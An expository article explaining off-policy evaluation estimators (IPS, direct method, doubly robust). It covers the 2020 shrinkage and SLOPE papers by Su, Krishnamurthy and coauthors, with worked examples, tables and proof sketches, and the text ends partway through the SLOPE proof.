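# Shrinking importance weights and choosing estimators in off-policy evaluation: two 2020 papers by Akshay Krishnamurthy and coauthors

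## Estimating a policy's value from data another policy collected

Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using only data that a different rule collected. The usual example is a news site that picks an article for the top of the page each time a reader arrives. The site logs the information it had about the reader, which article it showed and whether the reader clicked. Later, someone proposes another rule and wants to know how many clicks it would have produced. This can't be read directly from the log, because whenever the new rule would have picked a different article, nobody knows whether the reader would have clicked on it.

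Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used such a log from the Yahoo! front page. The log held about 40 million events from ten days in November 2009, when the site chose at random among the 20 or so articles available at any moment. Testing each new rule on part of the live traffic instead takes a good deal of engineering and may give some readers a worse page. Their offline method kept only the events in which the new rule would have chosen the article actually shown, and the click rates it produced were very close to the live ones. But with 20 articles, it discards 19 events in 20. A site with a smaller log, or one that mostly shows the articles it already believes are best, needs a method that discards less data.

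Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020) note in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* that safety and reliability are further reasons to evaluate a rule before deploying it. That paper and *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2020), by Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues, both appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. Yi Su of Cornell and Akshay Krishnamurthy of Microsoft Research in New York worked on both, the first with Pavithra Srinath of Microsoft Research and the second with Maria Dimakopoulou of Netflix and Miroslav Dudík of Microsoft Research. The shrinkage paper is about how to reduce the very large weights that the best-known estimators put on a few logged events. The other paper, usually known by the name of its method, SLOPE, is about how to choose one estimator from several when the right answer is unknown.

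### Contexts, actions and weights

The shrinkage paper works in the contextual bandit setting throughout, and the SLOPE paper does so in part. In each round, one sees a context x (here, information about the reader), takes an action a (an article) and observes a reward r between 0 and 1 (a click counts as 1), but never the rewards of the actions not taken. Contexts come independently from a fixed distribution, so the article shown does not affect who arrives next. The expected reward of action a in context x is written η(x,a).

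A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each context. The logging policy μ collected the data, and the target policy π is the one under evaluation. The value of π is the average reward it would earn if deployed:

V(π) = E over x of [ Σₐ π(a|x) η(x,a) ]

Suppose a site has two articles, A and B, and one kind of reader, so there is a single context. Readers click on A with probability 0.4 and on B with probability 0.6. The logging policy shows B 5% of the time, and the target policy would show it 80% of the time. The target policy's value is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. The average click rate in the log is about 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.41, and collecting more data with the logging policy would only bring it closer to 0.41.

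To correct for the mismatch one needs the importance weight,

w(x,a) = π(a|x) / μ(a|x),

which is how much likelier the target policy was than the logging policy to take the logged action. For B the weight is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. For A it is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21.

### Three estimators

Suppose the log holds n triples (xᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ), and write wᵢ for the weight of the i-th. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) averages the logged rewards after multiplying each by its weight:

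IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

In expectation, the weight cancels the logging probability. Within a context, Σₐ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)] · η(x,a) equals Σₐ π(a|x) η(x,a), the target's expected reward. IPS is therefore unbiased for any reward distribution, provided that the site knows the probabilities with which it chose its articles and the logging policy gives some chance to every action the target policy might take. If the logging policy never takes some of those actions, IPS misses their entire contribution, as a formula in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows. If the site had never shown B, IPS would have converged to 0.08 and missed the 0.48 that B contributes.

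The direct method (DM) does without weights. It relies on a reward predictor η̂(x,a), a fitted model of the expected reward, and averages the predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) η̂(xᵢ,a)

DM is unbiased only if the predictor's errors average out to zero under the target policy. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts typically fit the predictor without reference to the target policy, so it may be accurate about actions that hardly matter for π and poor about those that do. Suppose our site's predictor puts the click rate at 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. It is right about A, which makes up most of the log, but wrong about B, which rarely appears there. DM then returns 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48.

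The doubly robust estimator (DR) starts from DM and adds a weighted correction for the predictor's errors on the logged actions:

DR = DM + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − η̂(xᵢ,aᵢ))

If the weights are correct, the correction equals, on average, the gap between the true value and DM's estimate. This holds for any predictor, provided the analyst fits it on separate data. In the example, the correction adds 0.05 × 16 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.08, which raises the estimate from 0.48 to 0.56. If the predictor is perfect, the correction averages zero even when the weights are wrong. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because either correct weights or a perfect predictor is enough to make it right on average.

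In practice, both the recorded logging probabilities and the reward predictor may be somewhat off, and the bias of DR depends on the product of their errors. Dudík and colleagues show that this bias is the average, under the target policy, of (1 − μ/μ̂)(η̂ − η), where μ is the true logging probability, μ̂ is the recorded one, and η̂ − η is the predictor's error. Suppose the site recorded a probability of 0.04 for B when the true probability was 0.05. The weight on B becomes 20, and IPS overshoots by about 0.12. DR overshoots by only about 0.02, because it applies the faulty weight to the predictor's error of 0.1 rather than to the whole reward.

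### Bias, variance and 100 visits

The usual yardstick for an estimate V̂ is its mean squared error (MSE), the expected squared distance from the true value V. Let m be the average of V̂ over all the logs one might have drawn. Then V̂ − V = (V̂ − m) + (m − V), and squaring and averaging gives

MSE = E[(V̂ − m)²] + (m − V)² + 2(m − V) · E[V̂ − m].

The last term is zero because V̂ − m averages zero by the definition of m, which leaves the variance plus the squared bias. An unbiased estimator removes only the squared bias, so it can be a worse choice than a biased one if its variance is large.

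Back to the site, with n = 100 logged visits. DM always returns 0.48 here: there is one context, and the predictor is fixed. Its variance is zero and its MSE is the squared bias, 0.08² = 0.0064. For the other two, Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give a convenient formula. With correct weights, n times the MSE of DR is the sum of

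- E[w²σ²], where σ² is the variance of the reward given context and action, averaged over the logged actions;
- the variance across contexts of the target's expected reward, which is zero with a single context;
- the variance, over the logging policy's choice of action, of w(η̂ − η), averaged over contexts.

IPS is DR with a predictor that always outputs zero, so the same formula covers both. The click noise σ² is 0.24 for both articles. The first term is 3.08 for both estimators, and nearly all of it comes from article B, whose squared weight is 256. The third term is 4.30 for IPS and 0.12 for DR. The totals are 7.38 for IPS and 3.20 for DR, and dividing them by n gives the errors below.

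| Estimator | MSE, n = 100 | MSE, n = 1,000 | MSE, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.0738 | 0.0074 | 0.0007 |
| DR | 0.0320 | 0.0032 | 0.0003 |
| DM | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |

With 100 visits, the biased estimator, DM, is the most accurate. Its root-mean-square error is 0.08, compared with 0.18 for DR and 0.27 for IPS. The true value is 0.56.

In such a log, the site shows B about five times in 100 visits, and each click on B adds 16/100 = 0.16 to the IPS estimate. Five showings with three clicks give roughly the right answer. Seven showings with four clicks, which could easily happen by chance, give about 0.72. DR does better on that second log. Each click on B raises its estimate by 0.08 and each non-click lowers it by 0.08, so four clicks and three non-clicks leave it at about 0.56. But if the site shows B five times and gets four clicks, both estimators return about 0.72. DR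 removes most of the error caused by chance in how often B is shown, but not the error caused by chance in the clicks.

DR is weak in small samples because its correction multiplies r − η̂ by the weight, and with 0/1 rewards this difference is far from zero on almost every visit, however good the predictor. If η̂ were exactly right for both articles, the third term would vanish, but the MSE of DR at n = 100 would fall only from 0.0320 to 0.0308, still nearly five times the error of DM with its flawed predictor. Without the click noise, if each showing's reward equaled its mean, DR would have an error of 0.0012, well below DM's. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) also observes that, in general, DR lowers variance by predicting rewards but does not reduce the variance that the weighting itself introduces.

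### What more data changes

DR's MSE is 3.20/n, so it shrinks as the number of visits n grows, while DM's stays at 0.0064. The two are equal at about 500 visits. IPS needs about 1,150 visits to become more accurate than DM. At 10,000 visits, DM's MSE is about 20 times DR's.

DM's bias is permanent in this example only because the predictor is fixed. With one context and two articles, the site could replace its predictions with the observed click rates, and the bias would disappear as the log grew. Wang and colleagues cite a result that DM is optimal up to a constant factor in this single-context case, while IPS is not. At 100 visits this change would not help, since five showings of B are too few to learn from, and the new estimate would be no better than DR. When there are many contexts that seldom repeat, the site cannot rely on observed averages and has to fit a model, commonly a linear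 one. If the true click rates do not follow that form, the bias remains however long the log is.

In the shrinkage paper, Su and colleagues state that DR is asymptotically optimal if enough data yields sufficiently good reward predictors. Under that condition, as n grows, the error of DR approaches the best that theory allows, which is the sum of the first two terms above divided by n. But E[w²σ²] can still be large, and when a few weights are very large, the limit may not describe DR's actual error well until n is very large too.

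A different guarantee holds without the condition on predictors, but it leaves a similar gap. Wang and colleagues proved that when contexts are continuous, so that none repeats, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS or DR by more than a constant factor. But the constant is loose (their lower bound has a 700 in the denominator), and the worst case is one where the reward predictor is useless, while on ordinary problems it often helps. In their experiments, DR generally did well, but DM sometimes beat it by a wide margin.

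Earlier tests had found the opposite. Dudík and colleagues turned nine public classification datasets into bandit problems by revealing the loss of only one randomly chosen label per example. DM, with a linear model, had by far the largest bias, and DR had a lower error than IPS. But their logging policy chose uniformly among at most 26 labels, and most of the datasets had ten or fewer. No weight could therefore exceed 26, which favours weighted estimators. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes how both reward models and weighted estimators deteriorate as the number of actions grows, because many actions appear rarely or never in the log, forcing reward models to extrapolate, and small logging probabilities inflate the variance of the weighted estimates.

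On the two-article site, the choice between DM and DR can depend heavily on the predictor. If the predictor had put B's click rate at 0.58, DR would have needed about 12,000 visits to catch up with DM, but at 0.2 it would have been ahead after 50. An analyst with only the log sees about five showings of B in 100 visits, too few to tell these cases apart with any confidence. One response is to use an estimator between the two, which keeps DR's correction but clips or otherwise shrinks the largest weights and so accepts some bias. The analyst must still decide how far to shrink, which means choosing among estimators without knowing the true value.

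## Reducing large importance weights in the doubly robust estimator

Analysts had long clipped large weights as a rule of thumb, by picking a ceiling and lowering every weight above it. Su and colleagues asked instead which reduced weights follow from trying to make the MSE small. They keep the doubly robust estimator but replace each weight w with a smaller weight ŵ, somewhere between 0 and w:

DRs = DM + (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ,aᵢ) (rᵢ − η̂(xᵢ,aᵢ))

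Setting every ŵ to 0 gives DM, and leaving every ŵ equal to w gives DR.

Suppose the analyst lowers article B's weight from 16 to 4 on the two-article site. The correction then adds 0.05 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.02 on average instead of 0.08, so the estimate averages 0.50 and has a bias of 0.06. With 100 visits, the variance drops to 0.0021. The MSE is 0.0036 + 0.0021 = 0.0057, which is lower than both DM's 0.0064 and DR's 0.0320.

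At 100 visits, the best weight for B is about 2.7, with an MSE of 0.0054, so shrinkage can improve on DM only modestly. At 1,000 visits, the best weight is nearly 11, and the gain is larger, with an MSE of 0.0021 against 0.0032 for DR. Keeping the weight at 4 would then give an MSE of 0.0038, which is worse than not shrinking. The best weight also depends on the predictor. At 100 visits, it is about 0.13 if the predicted click rate for B is 0.58, and nearly 11 if the predicted rate is 0.2. All these figures use the true click rates, which an analyst doesn't have.

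### Bias and variance with smaller weights

DR is unbiased when the weights are correct, so the bias of DRs is the average amount by which it departs from DR:

Bias = |E[(ŵ − w)(r − η̂)]|

The expectation is over data from the logging policy. Shrinking a weight adds no bias where the predictor is right on average, and it adds the most bias where the weight was large and the predictor is far off.

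The variance is messier, because it also includes variation across contexts. By Proposition 1 of the shrinkage paper, one can work with a simpler quantity. Whenever 0 ≤ ŵ ≤ w,

| Var − (1/n) E[ŵ²(r − η̂)²] | ≤ 1/n.

The proof splits n times the variance into a part within contexts and a part between contexts. The part within contexts equals E[ŵ²(r − η̂)²] minus the average square of a context's mean correction. The weight converts this mean from an average under the logging policy to an average under the target policy of a number between −1 and 1, so its square is at most 1. The part between contexts is the variance of a mixture of true and predicted rewards, and it also lies between 0 and 1. Therefore, n times the variance differs from E[ŵ²(r − η̂)²] by at most 1, however large the weights are.

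In the example, with B's weight at 4, the simpler quantity is 0.002101 and the true variance is 0.002097. They are much closer than the proposition guarantees, since 1/n is 0.01 here, which is larger than the whole MSE. The guarantee is more informative when the weights are so large that E[ŵ²(r − η̂)²] is far above 1.

### Clipping from a worst-case bound

An analyst who knew the reward predictor's errors could choose the weights that minimise the squared bias plus the variance. Because these errors are unknown, Su and colleagues replace them with upper bounds, and different bounds lead to different weights.

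The more cautious bound assumes only that rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1. Then |r − η̂| is at most 1, which gives

Bias ≤ E[|ŵ − w|] and E[ŵ²(r − η̂)²] ≤ E[ŵ²].

The resulting bound on the MSE is (E[|ŵ − w|])² + E[ŵ²]/n + 1/n. Minimising it directly looks hard, because there is one unknown ŵ for every pair of context and action. But the bound depends on these unknowns only through two expectations, and it rises with each of them. If some other set of weights lowered one expectation without raising the other, it would also lower the bound. The best weights must therefore be a point where the only way to reduce one expectation is to accept more of the other. Both expectations are convex in ŵ, so each such point minimises a weighted sum of the two for some λ between 0 and infinity:

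2λ E[|ŵ − w|] + E[ŵ²]

This sum separates into one small problem per context and action. Raising ŵ slightly reduces the first part at the rate 2λ and increases the second at the rate 2ŵ. It pays to go on until ŵ reaches λ, or until it reaches w if that comes first. The solution is

ŵ = min(λ, w),

which is ordinary clipping. Su and colleagues call it pessimistic shrinkage, and the estimator DRps.

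The argument supports clipping as the form of shrinkage but doesn't determine how much to clip. In the example with B's weight at 4, the bound on the bias is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, ten times the true bias, because the bound allows for a prediction error of 1 on every showing of B. Minimising the MSE bound at 100 visits would put B's weight at about 13.3, and the actual MSE would then be 0.022, more than three times DM's. The analyst therefore has to choose λ by other means.

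### A smooth curve from the predictor's squared loss

The other bound takes the predictor's quality into account. Suppose the analyst fits η̂ by weighted least squares, giving each logged event an importance z(x,a) in the fit. The predictor's loss is L = E[z(r − η̂)²]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, gives

Bias ≤ √E[(ŵ − w)²/z] · √L.

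The same inequality bounds E[ŵ²(r − η̂)²] by √E[ŵ⁴/z] · √E[z(r − η̂)⁴]. Since the errors are at most 1, their fourth power is no larger than their square, so the last factor is at most √L. Su and colleagues also replace ŵ⁴ with the larger w²ŵ². Together these steps give

MSE ≤ E[(ŵ − w)²/z] · L + (1/n) √E[w²ŵ²/z] · √L + 1/n.

The paper's displayed version leaves out the 1/n on the middle term. This makes no difference to the argument, because the bound still rises with both expectations. As before, it is enough to minimise a weighted sum,

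λ E[(ŵ − w)²/z] + E[w²ŵ²/z].

For each context and action, setting the derivative to zero gives λ(ŵ − w) + w²ŵ = 0, since z cancels. Hence

ŵ = λw / (w² + λ).

This method is called optimistic shrinkage, and the resulting estimator is DRos. It is named for its bound, which Su and colleagues expect to be tighter when the predictor is good. As with clipping, λ = 0 gives DM and a very large λ gives DR.

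The two rules treat the largest weights very differently. With λ = 100, DRos never produces a weight above 5, so clipping at 5 is a natural comparison.

| Original weight | DRps, λ = 5 | DRos, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.99 |

Under DRos, the new weight peaks where the original equals √λ and then falls towards zero. An event with weight 100 counts about as much as one with weight 1, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the predictor for events with such large weights. This difference doesn't matter on the two-article site because only one weight is large. DRos with λ at about 85 also gives B a weight of 4 and leaves A's almost unchanged. The difference matters when a log contains many large weights of different sizes.

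The falling part of the curve comes from replacing ŵ⁴ with w²ŵ². With ŵ⁴, the best weight would solve 2ŵ³ + λŵ = λw and would keep rising with w, growing roughly as the cube root of w when w is large. The case for pushing the largest weights back towards zero is therefore weaker than the derivation first suggests, and depends more on how DRos performs in experiments.

### Ranked lists

A news portal may recommend a ranked list, or slate, instead of a single article. There are 1,860,480 ways to rank 5 out of 20 articles, so a log contains almost none of the possible lists, and ordinary importance weights become useless.

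Su and colleagues start from an existing estimator that assumes the expected reward is linear, meaning that each document adds a separate amount that depends on its position. A list is represented as a vector **a** of 100 zeros and ones, with an entry for each pairing of a document with a position. Let **q** be the average of **a** under the target policy, and Γ the average of **aa**ᵀ under the logging policy. The weight of a logged list is then (Γ†**q**)·**a**, where Γ† is the pseudo-inverse of Γ, which exists even when Γ has no ordinary inverse. This weight depends on how often documents appear in each position, so the log need not contain the target policy's exact list.

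The optimistic derivation gives the same formula here, λw/(w² + λ). Weights can now be negative, and the formula still works and preserves their sign. Proposition 2 is the counterpart of Proposition 1 and requires the lists the logging policy uses to be linearly independent. The allowance of 1/n grows to E[‖**v**‖₁²]/n, where **v** holds the coefficients that express **q** in terms of those lists. With single actions, ‖**v**‖₁ is 1 and the result reduces to Proposition 1.

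Su and colleagues tested the estimator on web-search data, with a logging policy that used 96 lists per query. Even with λ chosen from the data, its MSE was lower than the unshrunk doubly robust estimator's by a factor of at least 1.5. The reward was either a standard ranking score that satisfies the linearity assumption or a random reward with a mean based on that score. The experiment therefore didn't cover cases where linearity fails, such as when two nearly identical articles compete for the same click.

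### Neither shape wins everywhere

For single actions, Su and colleagues followed Dudík and colleagues in turning nine classification datasets from the UCI repository into bandit problems. The datasets have 4 to 26 classes and 214 to 20,000 examples, and choosing the correct class earns a reward of 1. In half the conditions, they flipped the reward with probability 0.25. They used six logging policies, ranging from ones similar to the target policy to ones built from different features, for a total of 9 × 6 × 2 = 108 conditions. They simulated 500 logs for each condition and used paired t-tests to decide whether one method beat another.

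These comparisons used oracle tuning, meaning that for each simulated log the experimenters picked the λ whose estimate was closest to the true value. The results therefore show the best each shape could achieve, and an analyst who doesn't know the true value would do worse.

The table gives the number of conditions in which each shape was significantly better than the other. The target policy took its preferred action with probability 0.9 in the main experiment and always took it in an additional experiment.

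| Reward predictor | Target 0.9: DRps | Target 0.9: DRos | Always: DRps | Always: DRos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (η̂ = 0) | 21 | 51 | 13 | 59 |
| z = 1 | 58 | 28 | 29 | 55 |
| z = w | 55 | 30 | 26 | 66 |
| z = w² | 55 | 29 | 30 | 67 |
| MRDR | 49 | 29 | 29 | 63 |

MRDR is an earlier method that fits the predictor to lower DR's variance. With the 0.9 target, optimistic shrinkage won mainly when there was no predictor, although its name suggests it would do best with a good one. With the deterministic target, which produces larger weights, it won more often with every predictor. Su and colleagues conclude that both shapes are worth including among the candidates.

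Shrinkage also changed which predictor worked best. The fitting weights hardly mattered for plain DR, where z = 1, z = w and z = w² were best or tied for best in 86, 90 and 85 of the 108 conditions. For DRs, with the better shape and the best λ, the counts were 44, 35 and 62, and z = w² was best without a tie in 35. This is probably because shrinkage makes the estimate rely on the predictor where the weights are large, and fitting with z = w² concentrates on those events. MRDR did worse than all three, with counts of 65 for DR and 18 for DRs. For the deterministic target, however, z = w did best, with 65 conditions against 54 for z = w². Su and colleagues suspect that the larger weights made the fit with w² too noisy.

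### Other ways to reshape the weights

The main competing estimator in the 2020 experiments was SWITCH, which comes from the same paper by Wang and colleagues as the error formula used earlier. Its doubly robust form keeps weights up to a threshold and sets larger ones to zero. On the two-article site, a threshold below 16 drops B's correction and gives an MSE of 0.0065 at 100 visits, while a higher threshold gives plain DR. Both have a higher MSE than the 0.0057 from lowering B's weight to 4.

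Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of rule to search for a good policy in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*. The best threshold differs between candidate policies, so they derive a formula for it instead of retuning it at every step of the search.

Metelli and colleagues proposed a gentler curve in 2021, a power mean of the weight and 1. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, give its general formula, ŵ = ((1 − λ)wˢ + λ)^(1/s). With s = −1 this is the harmonic correction,

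ŵ = w / (1 − λ + λw),

which always stays below 1/λ. For λ = 0.2, weights of 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 become about 1, 2.8, 3.6, 4.6 and 4.8. The curve levels off near 5, where clipping stops abruptly and DRos turns back down. It also raises weights below 1, so it isn't shrinkage in the strict sense used here.

Behnamnia and colleagues' own estimator doesn't assign a new weight to each event. It transforms the whole set of weighted rewards:

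LSE = (1/λ) log[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(λ wᵢ rᵢ) ], with λ < 0

When a weighted reward is very large, its exponential is nearly zero, so increasing the weighted reward further has almost no effect on the estimate. As λ approaches 0, the estimator approaches IPS.

One simulation compared LSE directly with the optimistic weights, using one context, 1,000 samples per log and 10,000 repetitions. In the milder of two settings, LSE had an MSE of 0.009, clipped IPS 0.052 and the power mean 0.063. Optimistic shrinkage had the highest MSE of the nine estimators, 0.292, mostly because of bias. In the heavier-tailed setting it came sixth with 24.0, compared with 0.67 for LSE, 134 for clipped IPS and 165 for the power mean. These results are poor evidence about DRos as Su and colleagues designed it. The simulation applied the weights without a reward predictor, so nothing compensated for the events they down-weighted.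 It also used unbounded rewards, while the derivation of DRos assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

*Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (2023) makes another direct comparison, but for learning a policy rather than evaluating one. One version of its method raises w to a power below 1. The resulting policies achieved higher reward than those learned with the corrections of Su and colleagues or Metelli and colleagues, especially when the logging policy was poor. Aouali includes the same comparison, so the two works don't provide separate tests. Both note that the two rival corrections were designed for evaluation and adapted to learning only by heuristics.

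The newer *From Weighting to Modeling* avoids dividing by small probabilities. It fits a smooth curve relating the reward, multiplied by the target policy's probability, to the logging probability, then adds up the fitted values over all actions. A version that also uses a reward predictor had a lower root-mean-square error than DR on all nine datasets tested, for example 0.045 against 0.075 on a letter-recognition task. The comparison covered only DM, IPS and DR, so it doesn't show whether the method improves on shrinkage.

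Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, divide each weight by the average weight in similar contexts. This did about as well as dividing by the overall average weight when the logging probabilities were correct. When they were wrong, it had lower error than dividing by the overall average on six of seven datasets, and it beat clipped IPS on all seven. They, too, did not compare their method with a shrunken doubly robust estimator.

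Shrinkage can also have little effect. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested six estimators on rules that treat a fixed share of a population, such as the customers most likely to respond to an offer. One of them, SWITCH with a threshold tuned on the logged data, was the same as plain DR in most cases. Li attributes this to the benchmark's design, which kept every logging probability at 0.02 or higher, so no weight could exceed 50. But on the two-article site, a weight of 16 is large enough for clipping to help at 100 visits, so the size of the log and the tuning rule probably matter too.

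## Two rules for choosing an estimator without knowing the true value

An analyst can test a reward predictor on events left out of the fit, because the log records the reward for each one. *Lepskĭi Principle in Supervised Learning* (2019) notes that choosing a setting by its error on held-out data works only because the analyst can measure that error. An estimate of a policy's value can't be tested this way, because its error is its distance from V(π), which the log doesn't contain. Measuring that error is therefore another off-policy evaluation problem, as Su and colleagues observe in the SLOPE paper.

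The variance is easy to estimate because, with a fixed predictor, DRs is an average of n independent terms, and the spread of those terms gives a sample variance. The bias is harder to estimate. The shrinkage paper replaces it with an upper bound, while SLOPE does not use an estimate of it at all.

### Minimising an upper bound on the error

Write θ for one complete configuration: a predictor, a shape of shrinkage and a value of λ. For every θ in a finite set Θ, the rule in the shrinkage paper computes

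BiasUB(θ)² + SampleVar(θ)

and selects the configuration with the smallest total. BiasUB is a bound on the bias, calculated from the log. With high probability it must be at least as large as the true bias, and it must be zero for unbiased estimators.

Theorem 3 of the shrinkage paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected configuration θ̂ satisfies

MSE(θ̂) ≤ min MSE(θ₀) + C log(|Θ|/δ) / n^(3/2),

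where the minimum runs over the unbiased configurations θ₀ and C is a constant. The MSE of θ̂ is at most its computed total plus the error in its sample variance, which is of order n^(−3/2). Since θ̂ has the smallest total, its total is no larger than that of any unbiased θ₀. For θ₀ the bias bound is zero, so its total is just its sample variance, which is again within order n^(−3/2) of its MSE. DR's own MSE falls only as 1/n, so the extra term becomes negligible as the log grows.

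This guarantees that the choice won't be much worse than plain DR when the log is large. It doesn't compare the choice with the biased candidates, which are the reason for shrinking weights. The proof also treats the largest weight as a fixed constant, so C may be large in the logs where shrinkage matters most.

The two-article site with 100 visits shows how far off the rule can be. If v is B's new weight, the true bias is 0.005 × (16 − v). The table shows the rule's choice under this bias and under each of the two bounds from the derivations of DRps and DRos, with the sample variance set to its expected value.

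| Used for the bias | Size | Chosen weight for B | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption-free bound | 0.05 × (16 − v) | 15.2 | 0.029 |
| Squared-loss bound, z = w² | 0.025 × (16 − v) | 13.3 | 0.022 |
| True bias | 0.005 × (16 − v) | 2.7 | 0.0054 |

With the assumption-free bound, the rule hardly shrinks the weights, and the result is barely better than DR's 0.0320. The squared-loss bound is half as large but still five times the true bias. It includes the randomness of the clicks as if it were prediction error. On article B, (r − η̂)² averages 0.25, and 0.24 of that is click noise, which causes no bias.

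### Estimating the bias directly

One can also estimate the bias itself by averaging (ŵ − w)(r − η̂) over the log. This average is the DRs estimate minus the DR estimate, so the method in effect treats the DR estimate as the true value, and the noise in DR carries over into the estimated bias. If the site shows B five times in 100 visits and gets three clicks, the estimated bias is correct and the rule sets B's weight to 2.7. With four clicks, the estimated bias triples and the weight rises to about 10. With four showings and two clicks, the estimated bias is zero for every v, and the rule shrinks the weight as far as it can.

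Su and colleagues tested two versions of the rule. DRs-direct computes the bias and both bounds as averages over the log and uses the smallest of the three. DRs-upper first adds twice the standard error to each, which is closer to what the theorem requires. In the log with three clicks from five showings, DRs-upper would set B's weight to about 13.7, with an MSE of 0.024.

They ran both versions on the 108 conditions described earlier. Each version chose between no predictor and the one fitted with z = w², and between the two shapes. The competitors were DM, SWITCH and self-normalised versions of IPS and DR, which divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the 54 conditions with deterministic rewards, DRs-upper had the best overall results by a large margin, and DRs-direct also beat the competitors in most conditions. When the experimenters flipped rewards at random, DRs-direct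 still did well but DRs-upper did considerably worse. Random rewards increase the standard errors, which probably makes DRs-upper stay closer to plain DR, as on the two-article site.

Su and colleagues recommend DRs-direct because it is more robust, although two other methods were best or tied for best more often. DRs-upper was best or tied in 56 conditions, DM in 39, DRs-direct in 27, and each of the other three in one.

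A further comparison tested eight variants of the rule to separate the effects of its parts, using the z = w² predictor and both shapes. The assumption-free bound alone was best or tied in 3 conditions, and the squared-loss bound alone in 4. The direct estimate of the bias was best or tied in 42, or 72 with the two standard errors added. Without a predictor, however, the assumption-free bound did best and was best or tied in 74 conditions, or 76 with the standard errors. The bounds that produced the two shapes therefore work poorly for choosing the amount of shrinkage when a predictor is available.

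In the ranked-list experiment, the improvement by a factor of 1.5 or more came from using the direct estimate of the bias to choose λ. The candidates were 15 geometrically spaced values and the two extremes, DM and no shrinkage. Oracle tuning over the same values did far better. Su and colleagues conclude that shrinkage needs better selection rules to reach its potential with ranked lists.

### SLOPE: comparing estimates with one another

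SLOPE adapts a method that Lepskii published in 1991 for a different problem, which Hütter and Mao (2017) describe in *Notes on Adaptive Estimation with Lepski's Method*. The goal is to estimate the value of an unknown function at a single point from noisy observations at evenly spaced points. Averaging over a narrow window around the point gives little bias but a lot of noise, while a wide window gives less noise but more bias. The best width depends on how smooth the function is, which is unknown. Lepskii's principle is to keep widening the window as long as the new average agrees with all the narrower ones, up to noise, because any larger difference must come from bias.

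For off-policy evaluation, let V̂₁, …, V̂_M be the candidate estimates. Each has a confidence width CNF(i), chosen so that with high probability every estimate lies within its own CNF of its own average. This concerns only random fluctuation, so the analyst can obtain it from the variance. The candidates go in order from the widest CNF to the narrowest, which should also take them from the least biased to the most biased. SLOPE then forms the intervals

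I(i) = [V̂ᵢ − 2CNF(i), V̂ᵢ + 2CNF(i)]

and selects the last index at which all the intervals so far share a point. Here is an example with four candidates.

| i | Estimate | CNF | Interval | Shared by all so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.32 to 0.72 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.25 to 0.35 | nothing |

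SLOPE selects the third candidate and returns 0.46. The fourth interval overlaps the first two but just misses the third.

The intervals extend two CNFs to each side, one to allow for random fluctuation and one for a bias of up to the same size. If the third and fourth candidates both had biases no larger than their CNFs, both intervals would contain the true value and so would overlap. They don't overlap, and bias rises along the list while CNF falls, so the fourth candidate's bias must be larger than its CNF.

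### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem uses a function B(i) that bounds the bias of candidate i. It makes two assumptions.

- **Validity:** the bias of each candidate is at most B(i), and with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within CNF(i) of its average.
- **Monotonicity:** B(i) ≤ B(i+1), and κ·CNF(i) ≤ CNF(i+1) ≤ CNF(i) for some constant κ > 0, so the widths fall but not too abruptly.

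Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected index î satisfies

|V̂_î − V| ≤ 6(1 + 1/κ) · minᵢ {B(i) + CNF(i)}.

This is an oracle inequality, meaning that the selected estimate's error is within a constant factor of the best error bound among the candidates. Unlike the theorem in the shrinkage paper, it also covers biased candidates.

The proof uses a balancing index b, the last one at which B(b) ≤ CNF(b). Such an index exists if, for instance, the first candidate is unbiased. The first step compares î with b. For every i up to b, B(i) ≤ B(b) ≤ CNF(b) ≤ CNF(i), so V̂ᵢ is within 2CNF(i) of V. All the intervals up to b therefore contain V, so SLOPE can't stop before b. The intervals of b and î share some point x. The distance from V̂_î to x is at most 2CNF(î), from x to V̂_b at most 2CNF(b), and from V̂_b to V at most 2CNF(b). Since CNF(î) ≤ CNF(b), the total is at most 6CNF(b).

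The second step compares b with the index i* that has the smallest B + CNF. If i* comes at or before b, then CNF(b) ≤ CNF(i*). If it comes after b, the candidate just after b already has a bias bound above its CNF, so

κ·CNF(b) ≤ CNF(b+1) ≤ B(b+1) ≤ B(i*).

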